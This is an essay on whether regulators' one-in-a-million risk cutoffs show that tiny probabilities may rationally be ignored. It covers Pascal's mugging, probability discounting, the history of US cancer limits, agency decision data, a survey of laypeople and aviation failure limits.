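# Do Regulators' Risk Cutoffs Show That Tiny Probabilities May Rationally Be Ignored?

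## The argument from regulators' cutoffs to ignoring tiny probabilities

Government agencies that regulate hazards often take no action when the probability of harm is below a cutoff. The most familiar cutoff is one in a million. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not require the cleanup of an inactive waste site if the site adds less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with the highest exposure reasonably expected there. By contrast, standard decision theory, which studies how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty, counts every possible outcome, however improbable. Some philosophers disagree, and think a rational agent may, or even should, ignore very small probabilities no matter how much is at stake. The agencies' practice appears to support these philosophers, but whether it does depends on what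 the agencies disregard and why.

### Expected utility and Pascal's mugging

On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an option X, one multiplies the utility u(o) of each possible outcome o by its probability p(o) and adds the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose a coastguard has one boat and two ships are in trouble. The crew will certainly save 10 people if they go to the first ship. If they go to the second, they have a 1 in 100 chance of saving 2,000 people and will otherwise save nobody. If utility is proportional to the number of lives saved, the first option has an expected utility of 10 and the second has 2,000 × 1/100 = 20, so the crew should go to the second ship.

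This sum works the same way for much smaller probabilities. If the chance falls to one in a million and the number of people rises to 20 million, the answer is still 20. However small the probability gets, a large enough prize makes up for it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calls accepting all such trades "probability fanaticism". On this view, for any good outcome that one could have for certain, and any probability above zero, there is some prize so great that the tiny chance of it is better.

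Pascal's mugging made this vivid for philosophers. Nick Bostrom published it as a short dialogue in 2009, building on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) retells the story with a man in a dark alley who tells Pascal that he has magical powers and will grant him 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal does not believe him, but suppose he puts the chance that the man is honest at one in a quadrillion. The offer is then worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, which is a good price for a wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller still, the mugger can promise more. An agent whose utility has no upper limit, and who has some credence above zero in every finite promise, will eventually hand over the wallet.

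The St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a 1713 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, poses an older puzzle of the same form. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The expected payout in dollars is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 without end. A player who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite fee for one game, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less.

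Some responses to the mugger keep every probability in the expected utility calculation. Pascal could hold that his credence in the mugger's promises should fall faster than the promised rewards grow. Or utility could have an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra happy days add almost nothing. The usual axioms of expected utility theory imply such a limit, but Kosonen finds it troubling in ethics because it makes saving some very large number of lives for certain better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion times as many. Anyone who finds these responses unsatisfactory has a reason to consider the blunter remedy of ignoring tiny probabilities.

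### Probability discounting and its thresholds

Probability discounting is the view that an agent should, or may, treat outcomes or states with probabilities below some threshold as having probability zero, whatever is at stake. In the simplest version, the agent supposes that none of the outcomes below the threshold will happen, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to one, and then maximizes expected utility. In the mugging, the agent would leave the magical happy days out of the calculation and choose between keeping a wallet and losing it.

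Bernoulli himself suggested this answer to his game. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a specific threshold. He observed that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores the possibility that he will die within the next twenty-four hours, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1, and he concluded that one may disregard any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less. His younger contemporary Condorcet arrived at 1 in 144,768 by similar reasoning. That figure is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry nobody. The leading modern proposal, in Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets a far lower threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. According to Kosonen, Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, within reason, and does not offer this figure as correct for everybody.

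Buffon inferred what a rational person ought to ignore from what men like him do ignore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this inference needs a further premise, that people's everyday reactions to risk are always rational, and asks why anyone should accept it. An argument from what regulators ignore needs a similar premise about regulators.

Even a very low threshold leaves much of the original problem in place. Kosonen recounts a case by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas in which a person with one year to live meets the devil, who offers to swap that year for a 0.999 probability of ten happy years. Each further deal multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a tenth of a percent. Every deal looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has a chance of about 1 in 5 sextillion of an unimaginably long life, and dies shortly afterwards. An agent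 who ignores probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion, and whose utility rises without limit with years of life, would still accept roughly the first 35,000 deals, and would by then be almost as sure to die. The agent would then refuse the next deal, although it is no worse than the earlier ones. A higher threshold would make the agent stop sooner, but would also mean ignoring chances that people do take seriously. Discounting also has consistency problems, because small probabilities add up.

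Discounters also disagree about how strong the view should be. Monton holds that we *should* discount very small probabilities to zero, "regardless of the utilities." Nicholas J. J. Smith, in a 2014 article, defends only a permission. His principle is that for every lottery in every decision problem, there is some threshold above zero such that the agent *need not* consider outcomes less probable than that to decide fully rationally. Smith argues that decision theory already has a norm of ignoring outcomes with probability zero, and that no practical norm can demand infinite precision, so an agent who treats a sufficiently small probability as zero has satisfied the norm. He lets the threshold vary from one decision to the next, which stops an agent from ignoring half a million separate one-in-a-million chances by applying the same number to each. His principle therefore doesn't support using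 a single threshold for every decision, as agencies tend to do.

### What a regulator's cutoff measures

Regulators and their critics call these cutoffs *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. On the legal scholar Adler's broad definition, a procedure for choosing policies contains a de minimis cutoff if the decision maker must check whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold, and the answer affects the choice in some way.

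The phrase "in some way" covers several different practices. One agency may permit whatever falls below the cutoff and ban whatever exceeds it. Another may permit whatever falls below and require a full cost-benefit analysis of the rest. A third may apply a different test to every policy but leave improbable events out of its calculations. Only the third practice resembles probability discounting in form, because only the third agency calculates as if a possible event had no chance of happening. An agency that permits a food additive because its risk is below one in a million has judged the risk acceptable, but it need not have treated the risk as zero.

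The probabilities differ as well, since "one in a million" can describe different kinds of risk. Many cutoffs concern individual risk, the probability that one specified person, often the most exposed one, comes to harm from a given source. Societal risk concerns the probabilities of different numbers of deaths in a whole population. Suppose two plants each have ten million neighbors. The first gives every neighbor an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that kills all ten million. Individual risk is the same at both plants, and so is the expected number of deaths, ten. But the first plant will almost certainly kill several people, while the second will almost certainly kill nobody.

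The cutoffs also cover different periods. The EPA's figure for waste sites is for a lifetime, while other figures are annual. An annual risk of one in a million comes to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years, so two agencies that both quote "one in a million" may differ seventyfold in the risk they tolerate.

Agencies usually understand their individual cutoffs as limits on how much a source adds to a person's risk, whereas probability discounting applies to the probability of an outcome. Adler gives the example of Jim, whose chance of cancer is 0.01 without exposure to some toxin and 0.0101 with it, so the toxin's incremental risk is 0.0001. Suppose instead that a source adds only one in a million, raising Jim's chance of cancer from 0.01 to 0.010001. Both probabilities are far above a discounting threshold, so a discounter who considers the outcome "Jim gets cancer" has nothing to ignore.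 Only the difference between the probabilities is tiny. (Condorcet's figure was also a difference of this sort.) Discounting applies to the case only if the outcome is described as "this source causes Jim's cancer," a reading that Adler also allows but thinks is less common among risk assessors.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from regulators' practice runs as follows.

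1. Regulators disregard risks below about one in a million.
2. They are reasonable to do so.
3. The best explanation of why this is reasonable is that probabilities so small carry no weight in a rational decision.
4. So a rational agent may ignore such probabilities, however much is at stake.

The first step is roughly true of the best-known cancer rules, though not of every agency. According to Adler, the US workplace safety regulator uses a much looser standard and does not regulate a carcinogen when the added lifetime risk to a worker is substantially below one in a thousand. The second step gives the argument a premise about regulators that Buffon lacked about men of fifty-six. It is somewhat plausible, because agencies have expert staff and answer to courts and legislatures, but Adler disputes it.

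The argument depends mostly on its third step. A cutoff for individual risk holds the stakes fixed, since the harm in question is always one person's death or illness. When the stakes are fixed, a small probability always comes with a small expected loss. Suppose that preventing a death is worth ten million dollars. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is then worth ten dollars to each person who bears it, and an agency might well decide that so small a benefit doesn't justify the cost of a cleanup or a lengthy study. Either a believer in expected utility or a probability discounter could write that rule, so the rule alone doesn't show which reasoning is behind it. The first two steps therefore don't support the words "however much is at stake" in the conclusion. To separate the two explanations, one has to look at what regulators do when the probability stays tiny and the possible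 harm grows.

The standard theory itself implies something close to a threshold. According to one of its axioms, continuity, if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then they prefer a gamble between A and C to B, provided that the chance of C is small enough. So for any given disaster, there is a probability low enough that the person will run the risk for an ordinary benefit, but this probability is lower for worse disasters. For a benefit of $10, a person who values money evenly will accept a chance of losing $1,000 if it is below 1 in 100, and a chance of losing $1 million only if it is below 1 in 100,000. The probability discounter needs a threshold that stays the same as the stakes rise, and continuity does not provide one.

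The kind of probability may matter as well. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes rounding low objective chances down to zero from doing the same with low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. An argument for the first may not justify the second. According to Adler, agencies' individual cutoffs involve frequencies, such as the share of exposures that cause cancer. Pascal has no data on how often such magicians are honest, so his one in a quadrillion is only a degree of belief. Even a complete justification of the cancer rules might therefore have no bearing on his case.

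### Who has argued this way

Defenders of discounting mostly argue for it on grounds other than regulators' cutoffs. Monton appeals to the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, in which people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up destitute or close to death for no good reason. Smith relies on the point about precision. Kosonen mentions de minimis principles in only one footnote of her survey of the view, where she calls them a "related discussion" and refers readers to Martin Peterson's 2002 article, among others. Peterson also wrote the encyclopedia entry on the St. Petersburg paradox. When he discusses ignoring small probabilities there, he does not appeal to regulators, and he criticizes Buffon for drawing an "ought" from an "is."

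Formal theories that add a threshold to expected utility take the term "de minimis", and the analogy that goes with it, from risk management. Their support comes from everyday judgment, such as driving to the shops without weighing the chance of a fatal crash, and from Pascal's mugging and similar puzzles. Such a theory can include the threshold as an input without specifying its value. Accepting the theory does not commit anyone to the agencies' practice, and the common complaint that the agencies' numbers are arbitrary does little to weaken it.

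The closest thing in print to the four-step argument is the "probability-threshold position," which the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1985) describes and rejects in *Technological risk and small probabilities*. On this position, society ought to ignore any risk that causes an average annual probability of death below one in a million. She wrote that it underlay most public policy on acceptable risk, especially in the United States. She examined three defenses of it: a decision-theoretic argument that she attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow, an ontological argument by Comar and Gibson, and an epistemological argument by Starr and Whipple. She thinks all three fail. Her most frequent objection is that they assume the size of a probability is enough by itself to make a risk acceptable. She would have policymakers weigh risks, costs and benefits by ethical criteria instead.

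Her reply to Arrow and the others bears directly on the third step, which also treats the size of the probability as the whole explanation. But the defenses she criticizes argue from general considerations about choice, existence or knowledge to a policy of ignoring small risks, whereas the four-step argument starts from the policy and concludes with a claim about rational choice. If it needed Arrow's argument to show that the policy is reasonable, the policy would add nothing, and a discounter could rely on Arrow alone. The agencies' practice counts as independent evidence only if there is some reason to trust it that does not already assume that tiny probabilities carry no weight.

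Many writers have observed that de minimis cutoffs conflict with expected utility theory. The conflict alone does not show which of the two to give up. Adler accepts the theory and doubts the cutoffs.

### How strong a conclusion

"Regulators are right to ignore small risks" could support any of three claims about rational choice, and they differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is that ignoring small probabilities is a sensible working procedure. Agencies have limited staff and time, and dismissing trivial cases quickly leaves more of both for serious ones. Anyone who maximizes expected utility can agree. But a shortcut is worth taking only while the expected harm from its errors is smaller than the benefit of the effort it saves, and that may no longer hold once somebody points to an enormous possible harm. The procedure may excuse Pascal for not listening to the mugger, but it gives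 him no reason to refuse once he has listened and calculated that paying has the higher expected utility.

A stronger claim is that even an ideal reasoner, who can calculate instantly and without effort, may ignore tiny probabilities. N. J. J. Smith holds this view, and it is the fourth step of the argument. It implies that Pascal may either keep his wallet or give it away without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore objects that a mere permission does not stop anybody from paying a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game.

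Monton makes the strongest claim, that we are rationally required to ignore tiny probabilities, so anyone who pays the mugger has made a mistake. Regulators' practice is weak support for this claim even if every step of the argument holds. If an agency acts reasonably in ignoring a risk of one in two million, it does not follow that a more cautious agency with money to spare would be unreasonable to investigate it.

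A further difficulty is that one in a million is about two billion times Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. By his threshold, a one-in-a-million chance counts in full, so if the regulators' practice is reasonable, the reason cannot be that such chances carry no weight. A discounter who shares Monton's threshold must therefore reject the third step. Buffon and Condorcet could accept it, since Buffon's threshold is 100 times one in a million and Condorcet's is about seven times. But they would have to extend it to every kind of stake, and treat a 1 in 200,000 chance of the death of everyone on Earth as no chance at all. With a population of eight billion, that chance amounts to 40,000 expected deaths.

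## The one-in-a-million cancer limit: small chances spread over many people

The cutoff that US agencies quote most often is a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, a much smaller stake than the death of everyone on Earth. Agencies that treat this risk as negligible usually mean the added chance that one highly exposed person will get cancer over a lifetime of about seventy years, which averages about 1.4 in 100 million per year. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, puts an American's lifetime chance of cancer from all causes at one in three. A source exactly at the limit would raise that chance from 0.333333 to 0.333334.

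### How agencies calculate and apply the limit

Nobody can observe an increase this small, so agencies calculate it. For low doses, they multiply a person's daily intake of the chemical by a slope factor, which is the added lifetime cancer risk per unit of daily intake. Suppose someone takes in 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day, and the slope factor is 0.01 per milligram per kilogram per day. The added risk is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Potency figures for chemicals at US waste sites have historically come from the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System. State agencies and foreign regulators have also relied on this system, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

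The calculated risks tend to be too high. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) point out in *Cancer risk management* that agencies generally assume maximum exposure and a straight-line relation between dose and cancer, with no safe dose. For the sweetener saccharin, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an upper limit of 1,200 cancer deaths a year and said the true number could be as low as zero. When the calculated risk is one in a million, the true risk may therefore be much smaller, or zero.

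Agencies also differ in whose risk they calculate and how they use the result. The table lists four rules that Adler describes. The FDA's rule covers only additives outside the Delaney Clause, a 1958 ban on any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces.

| Agency and subject | Whose risk counts | Added lifetime cancer risk | What happens below the line |
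|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, inactive waste sites | A person with the highest exposure reasonably expected | 1 in a million | The EPA requires no cleanup |
| EPA, carcinogenic air pollutants | The most exposed person | 1 in a million | The EPA need not consider tightening the industry's emissions standard |
| FDA, carcinogenic food additives | A consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in a million | The FDA can license the additive |
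| OSHA, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole working life | Substantially below 1 in 1,000 | OSHA does not regulate the substance |

A risk below the cutoff can still be regulated and included in calculations. A factory whose emissions fall below the air-pollution cutoff must still meet the existing standard, which the EPA bases on what control technology can achieve. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Chemical Risk Guide* describes a calculator that shades results orange above one in a million, red above 1 in 10,000 and black above 1 in 100. Smaller results still appear, but without shading.

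A risk above the line does not always lead to action, either. The EPA bases its screening levels for chemicals on a target cancer risk of one in a million, but warns in its *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs) User's Guide* that they "are not cleanup standards." Kelly reports that under the 1990 rules for hazardous waste sites, one in a million is a "point of departure" for discussion, and anything up to 1 in 10,000 can be "generally acceptable." In practice, then, agencies often use the line to decide when to look at a risk more closely. Whipple, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter based partly on a 1984 talk, adds that regulators are unlikely to act on many of the risks a formal cutoff would exclude, whatever approach they use.

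### Where one in a million came from

The number goes back to a food scare shortly before Thanksgiving 1959. According to Kelly, officials found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and the US health secretary wanted to know which carcinogens were safe and at what doses. The question reached Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *'Safety' Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, answered that no experiment can establish absolute safety. An experiment can only help to show whether a risk exceeds a stated level, so someone has to choose that level. They suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety" and gave a method for extrapolating from animal tests to a dose that would meet it.

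Mantel and Bryan called this definition arbitrary and said that others could use different ones as conditions required. According to Kelly, when someone asked Mantel how he had chosen the number, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

The FDA needed such a number because farmers gave cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug, to make them grow faster, and the law allowed drugs of this kind only if they left no residue in human food. Whether a laboratory finds a residue depends on how sensitive its test is, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test must be, and it tied the answer to a level of cancer risk. More broadly, according to Rodricks (2019) in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, federal authorities had come to regard carcinogens as unsafe at any dose, while the number of known carcinogens was growing quickly and nobody had a systematic way of dealing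 with them.

The FDA's "Sensitivity of the Method" notices (1973, 1977 and 1979) record how the permitted risk changed. The 1973 proposal adopted Mantel and Bryan's figure of 1 in 100 million, and the FDA called the resulting exposure level "arbitrary but conservative." The final rule of 1977 raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. Rodricks credits the change to Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's general counsel until 1975.

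In 1979, the FDA justified its one-in-a-million limit by comparing what people lose under a strict limit with what they gain in safety. It had found the older limit "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health." It wanted a level that would not significantly increase human cancer risk but would otherwise "be as high as possible," so that farmers and food producers could use the products. This rule still looks the most like probability discounting of all the cancer rules, because the FDA could treat a residue as no residue if its risk was below one in a million, and Kelly reports that the agency described the risk as "essentially zero." But an official who gave no weight to a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer would not have needed to ask whether the extra safety was worth having.

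The FDA also admitted that it had trouble choosing between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and said it picked the smaller number out of caution. The older method for setting safe doses of chemicals divides a dose that appears harmless by a safety factor, often 100, without estimating a probability. The FDA concluded in its 1979 notice that for carcinogens it had "squarely to face the level of risk."

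Kelly complains that other agencies then borrowed the number for purposes it did not suit. She and her colleagues telephoned federal and state agencies, the White House, environmental groups and former EPA administrators. No official at an agency that used the one-in-a-million criterion could tell them where it came from. One guessed it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another had assumed people just liked the phrase. In her account, the FDA meant the number as a screening level, below which it would look no further, and other agencies turned it into the highest risk anyone should accept. She compares this to an agency that cannot measure speeds below one mile per hour, treats slower cars as stationary, and then finds that others have made one mile per hour the highway speed limit.

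Kelly thinks the cutoff makes agencies too strict, at a cost of billions of dollars, rather than letting them ignore too much. She also overstates the case for calling it arbitrary. She counts only two public comments on the rules, but the FDA reports in its 1979 notice that many comments had called the 1973 figure needlessly strict, and that outside suggestions ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. So the FDA considered the matter, changed its mind and gave reasons.

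That is some evidence of considered judgment, but only about how much cancer risk to accept in exchange for cheaper meat and useful drugs. It gives much less support to the agencies that copied the number. A former FDA lawyer told Kelly that people repeated the number until it seemed like firm policy, and the EPA's own target risks for arsenic differed a millionfold between regulations. Someone who wants to learn from regulators' expertise therefore has little reason to trust the exact figure. The FDA's reasons were also about costs and benefits, so trusting them would not lead to probability discounting.

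### What agencies did in 132 decisions

We may learn more from agencies' decisions than from the numbers they quote. Travis and colleagues collected 132 federal decisions about carcinogens for which the agency had estimated the risk beforehand. They took the estimates from official notices and supporting documents and accepted them at face value, because these were the figures the officials had when they decided. Where they could, they recorded the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of extra cancers in that population. They then checked whether the agency had acted to reduce the risk.

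At the extremes, the individual's risk determined whether agencies acted. They regulated every chemical that gave the most exposed members of the public a lifetime risk above 4 in 1,000. They did not act on risks below one in a million, except in one FDA decision.

The results in between were less clear. For 58 decisions, Travis and colleagues had both the individual risk and the size of the exposed population, which ranged from 9,700 people to all 230 million Americans. Population size alone was not strongly correlated with whether an agency regulated. A pattern appeared when they plotted individual risk against the expected number of cancers and added 19 workplace decisions to cover small groups at high risk. Agencies never acted on individual risks below 1 in 10,000 for small groups, or below one in a million when a chemical reached the whole country. They always acted on risks above about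 4 in 1,000 for small groups, and above about 3 in 10,000 for the whole country.

Agencies tolerated an individual risk a hundred times greater when few people were exposed, and they usually cited the low expected number of cancers. If they had ignored small risks because the probabilities were too small to count, the threshold should not have depended on how many other people faced the same risk. The EPA, for example, declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants although the most exposed people faced a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, far above any threshold that a discounter has proposed. It wrote that this risk alone "might well have led to a decision to regulate," but it also considered the cost and the expected total of a small fraction of one death a year.

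The agencies did not base their decisions on expected cancers alone either. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to each of 9,700 people means about one expected extra cancer, while a risk of one in a million to each of 230 million people means 230. To allow the same expected number in both populations, an agency would have needed a national cutoff more than 200 times lower than the one Travis and colleagues found.

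The cost of control can explain much of this. Suppose that removing an additive from the food supply would cost $20 per consumer and eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of death for each. At $10 million per death prevented, the removal is worth only $10 per consumer. The cost is twice the benefit whether there is one consumer or 230 million, because both grow in proportion to the number of consumers. Cleaning up a waste site, by contrast, costs the same whether ten or ten thousand people live nearby, so only the benefit grows with population. An agency that maximized expected utility would therefore make its cutoff for individual risk depend on population for hazards like the waste site, but not for hazards like the additive.

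Travis and colleagues' cost figures fit this explanation. For risks between the two extremes, agencies regulated when the cost per life saved was below about two million dollars and generally did not when it was higher. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) likewise read the study as showing that population size and the cost of control played varying roles in decisions about the smaller risks.

However, the cost data covered only 23 chemicals, and almost all the decisions behind the population pattern came from the Reagan administration. Travis and colleagues say that before 1980, people generally agreed on a cutoff of one in a million, regardless of population size. That consensus is closer to what a discounter would want, because the cutoff didn't depend on how many people were at risk. But when more people are at risk of cancer, more cancers will probably occur, and the discounter's theory is about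 harms that probably won't occur.

### From one person's risk to a nation's deaths

Whipple illustrates the difference with an annual risk of one in a million, which is seventy times the usual cancer limit. If 1,000 people each face this risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 per year, or one death in a thousand years. If all 230 million Americans of the time face it, the expected number is 230 per year. A rule based only on individual risk treats the two situations alike. Whipple thinks it is common sense that society should spend more to save 230 lives than to save a thousandth of one.

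The chance that *somebody* dies changes even more. If each person has a probability p of dying, each survives with probability 1 − p. If the N people's risks are independent, they all survive with probability (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death in a given year, the chance that at least one of them dies is about 0.001. That chance passes one half at about 693,000 people. With 230 million Americans, the chance that nobody dies that year is about 1 in 10^100, so at least one death is almost certain. The usual limit applies to lifetime risk, which makes the yearly risk smaller. Even so, a carcinogen that gave each of those Americans an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million would cause about 3.3 cancers in an average year, with a 96 percent chance of at least one.

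A regulator who permits such a chemical accepts a loss that is small compared with the population but almost sure to happen. When Pascal ignores the mugger, he disregards a vast gain that will almost certainly never come. The tiny probability in the regulator's case is the chance that the harm falls on a particular person. A discounter who considered the deaths in the whole population could not ignore them, because the probability that some occur is close to one.

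The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and often they are not. Whipple notes that for many low exposures there is no direct evidence of risk, only evidence that much higher exposures are dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a chemical causes cancer at low doses, and that if it does, each person's risk is 1 in 100,000. Each person's overall risk is still one in a million, and the expected number of cancers among 230 million people is still 230. But there is a 90 percent chance that the chemical causes no cancers and a 10 percent chance that it causes about 2,300.

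A 1 in 10 chance of 2,300 cancers is still far too high for a discounter to ignore. The case would test discounting only if the doubt were so great that harm to anyone was very unlikely, and if any harm that did occur would have an enormous number of victims. An explosion at an industrial plant fits that description better than a food additive does, and regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

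### Celebratory gunfire

A discounter might apply the threshold to each person separately. The regulator would then treat the chance that the chemical will kill Jim as zero, do the same for his neighbor and everyone else in the country, and count no deaths at all. Kosonen, who defends discounting in the same thesis, shows why this cannot be the right way to judge what is best overall.

In a case she calls Celebratory Gunfire, a person celebrating in a crowd fires a gun into the air, and everybody feels a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet has a negligible chance of hitting any particular person but is very likely to hit someone. Suppose, for example, that there are two million people and a 90 percent chance that the bullet hits one of them. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 2.2 million. If they ignore every risk below one in a million, each of them counts the excitement but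 not the danger, so the shot counts as good for everyone.

Ex Ante Pareto is the plausible principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person, given the chances it brings them. Together with discounting, it implies that the shot is good. This is hard to accept, since the bullet will probably wound somebody in exchange for a few seconds of fun. Kosonen concludes that discounters have to give up Ex Ante Pareto, because otherwise they would permit "arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefits." Someone who accepts expected utility theory avoids the conflict by counting each person's small risk, and these risks add up to 0.9 expected injuries.

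This problem is most serious for discounters who take their threshold from regulators. If everyone in a large city faced a risk just below one in a million, the chance that someone came to harm would be substantial. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion. If everyone on Earth faced a risk just below that, the chance that anyone came to harm would be only about 1 in 250,000.

A discounter's best reply is that each person may still ignore the risk to themselves. Kosonen thinks it is sometimes permissible to care only about what is good for particular people, such as oneself, one's family or one's friends, instead of what would be best overall. Someone at the celebration who is thinking only of their own safety may ignore the bullet, and a shopper may ignore a trace of a carcinogen in a can of soup. On this view, what is good for each person can differ from what is good overall, and Kosonen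 accepts this as a drawback of discounting.

The reply is reasonable for someone deciding about their own risks, but it doesn't help the argument from regulators' practice. The person with the gun can't use it, because they impose the risk on the whole crowd, and neither can a regulator who decides for a whole country. A regulator has to consider how many people will die, and it may be almost certain that at least one will. So even if it is correct to discount tiny probabilities, an agency that permits a nationwide risk of one in a million needs some other justification, for instance that preventing 230 cancers would cost more than it is worth.

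Fairness could also justify a limit on individual risk, because capping the risk to the most exposed person ensures that nobody bears a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit. Whipple thinks individual limits are appropriate where some people face relatively high risks, but he warns that they can lead agencies to misallocate resources when a large population faces a low or moderate risk. An agency can limit individual risk for the sake of fairness and still give every probability its full weight.

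### What laypeople call negligible

The agencies' number may deserve more trust than its history suggests if the public shares it. Nobody had checked whether it does until Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson surveyed 1,350 laypeople for *At last, empirical elicitations of the magnitudes of those risks (and costs!)* (2023), asking one group about risks and a separate group about costs.

The risk survey began with a lesson on probability and a short test. It then described a hypothetical consumer product that exposed people to chemicals or radiation and could give them a rare, incurable and rapidly fatal disease. Respondents filled in the blank in "1 in ___" with the lifetime probability they would consider "effectively zero." They were reminded that there are many other lethal hazards and that the probabilities can add up. Respondents also gave the level at which they would object, on ethical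 grounds, to ever having to face the risk. The second group answered similar questions about costs that the government imposes to reduce risks.

Answers varied widely, but the typical negligible risk was 1 in 770,000, close to the agencies' one-in-a-million limit. The typical intolerable risk was 1 in 570. The typical negligible cost was $25 a year, and the typical intolerable cost was $775 a year.

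In *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, Shrader-Frechette (2024) welcomes the survey and thinks it supports the one-in-a-million level, but she doubts that all the respondents understood the question. In the risk group, 30 percent got none of the four elementary probability questions right, and only 27 percent got three or four. The respondents were also younger and better educated than American adults overall, so a representative sample might have done worse.

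She also questions the survey question's apparent assumption that a single probability can be "effectively zero" in all circumstances. People may accept one level of risk from a useful product and another from a nearby incinerator without thinking that either risk is zero. The survey also told respondents that scientists could confirm the product's risk exactly, which they cannot do for real chemicals.

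Finkel and Johnson also had to answer a philosophical objection from Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), who argue in *Against the de minimis principle* that a threshold for ignoring risks has no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. Either following it means ignoring things people should not ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or ordinary people with limited information cannot apply it. Finkel and Johnson reply that their negligible level gives everyone a small probability of death but makes no particular person's death certain. But across 230 million people, a probability of 1 in 770,000 means about 300 deaths. Nobody can say in advance who will die, but a policymaker who knows that about 300 people will die can hardly treat the number as zero.

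Even if the survey measured public opinion accurately, it held the stakes fixed at one person's death, as the agencies' cutoffs do. Nobody asked respondents whether a 1 in 770,000 chance of human extinction was also effectively zero.

The cost survey points to a simpler explanation of the answers. The typical respondent thought a cost of $25 a year too small to matter, which comes to $1,750 over seventy years. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 in 770,000 chance of death is worth about $13. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys, but it suggests that people will dismiss a certain expense over a hundred times larger than the value of avoiding the risk they dismiss. Since the expense is certain, they dismiss it because it is small, and a one-in-a-million chance of one death is a small loss too.

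## Airliner failures and playground paint: small risks that add up

An airliner crash is a far larger loss than one person's cancer, and aviation regulators set much lower probability limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs. Under its current guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), any failure of an airplane's systems that would kill two or more people should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes the same figure in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

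### Why one in a billion

The figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the airplane's own systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that all the systems of a new design together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking this meant adding up the probabilities of every dangerous failure, a task the FAA describes as "onerous and somewhat impractical." The officials instead assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 types of catastrophic failure, and gave each type an equal share of the total:

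1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

EASA acknowledges that the choice of 100 was arbitrary.

Such a small limit matters because airliners fly so much. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If one type of failure had a chance of exactly one in a billion per hour on every jet, it would cause about one accident every thirteen years. With all 100 types at that limit, there would be about eight accidents a year. If the limit were one in a million instead, each type at the limit would cause about 78 accidents a year, and all 100 would cause about 7,800.

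Real airliners do better than the limit. Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents, including collisions, from 2016 to 2025. The count leaves out the 2025 crash of Air India Flight 171, whose cause was still undetermined.

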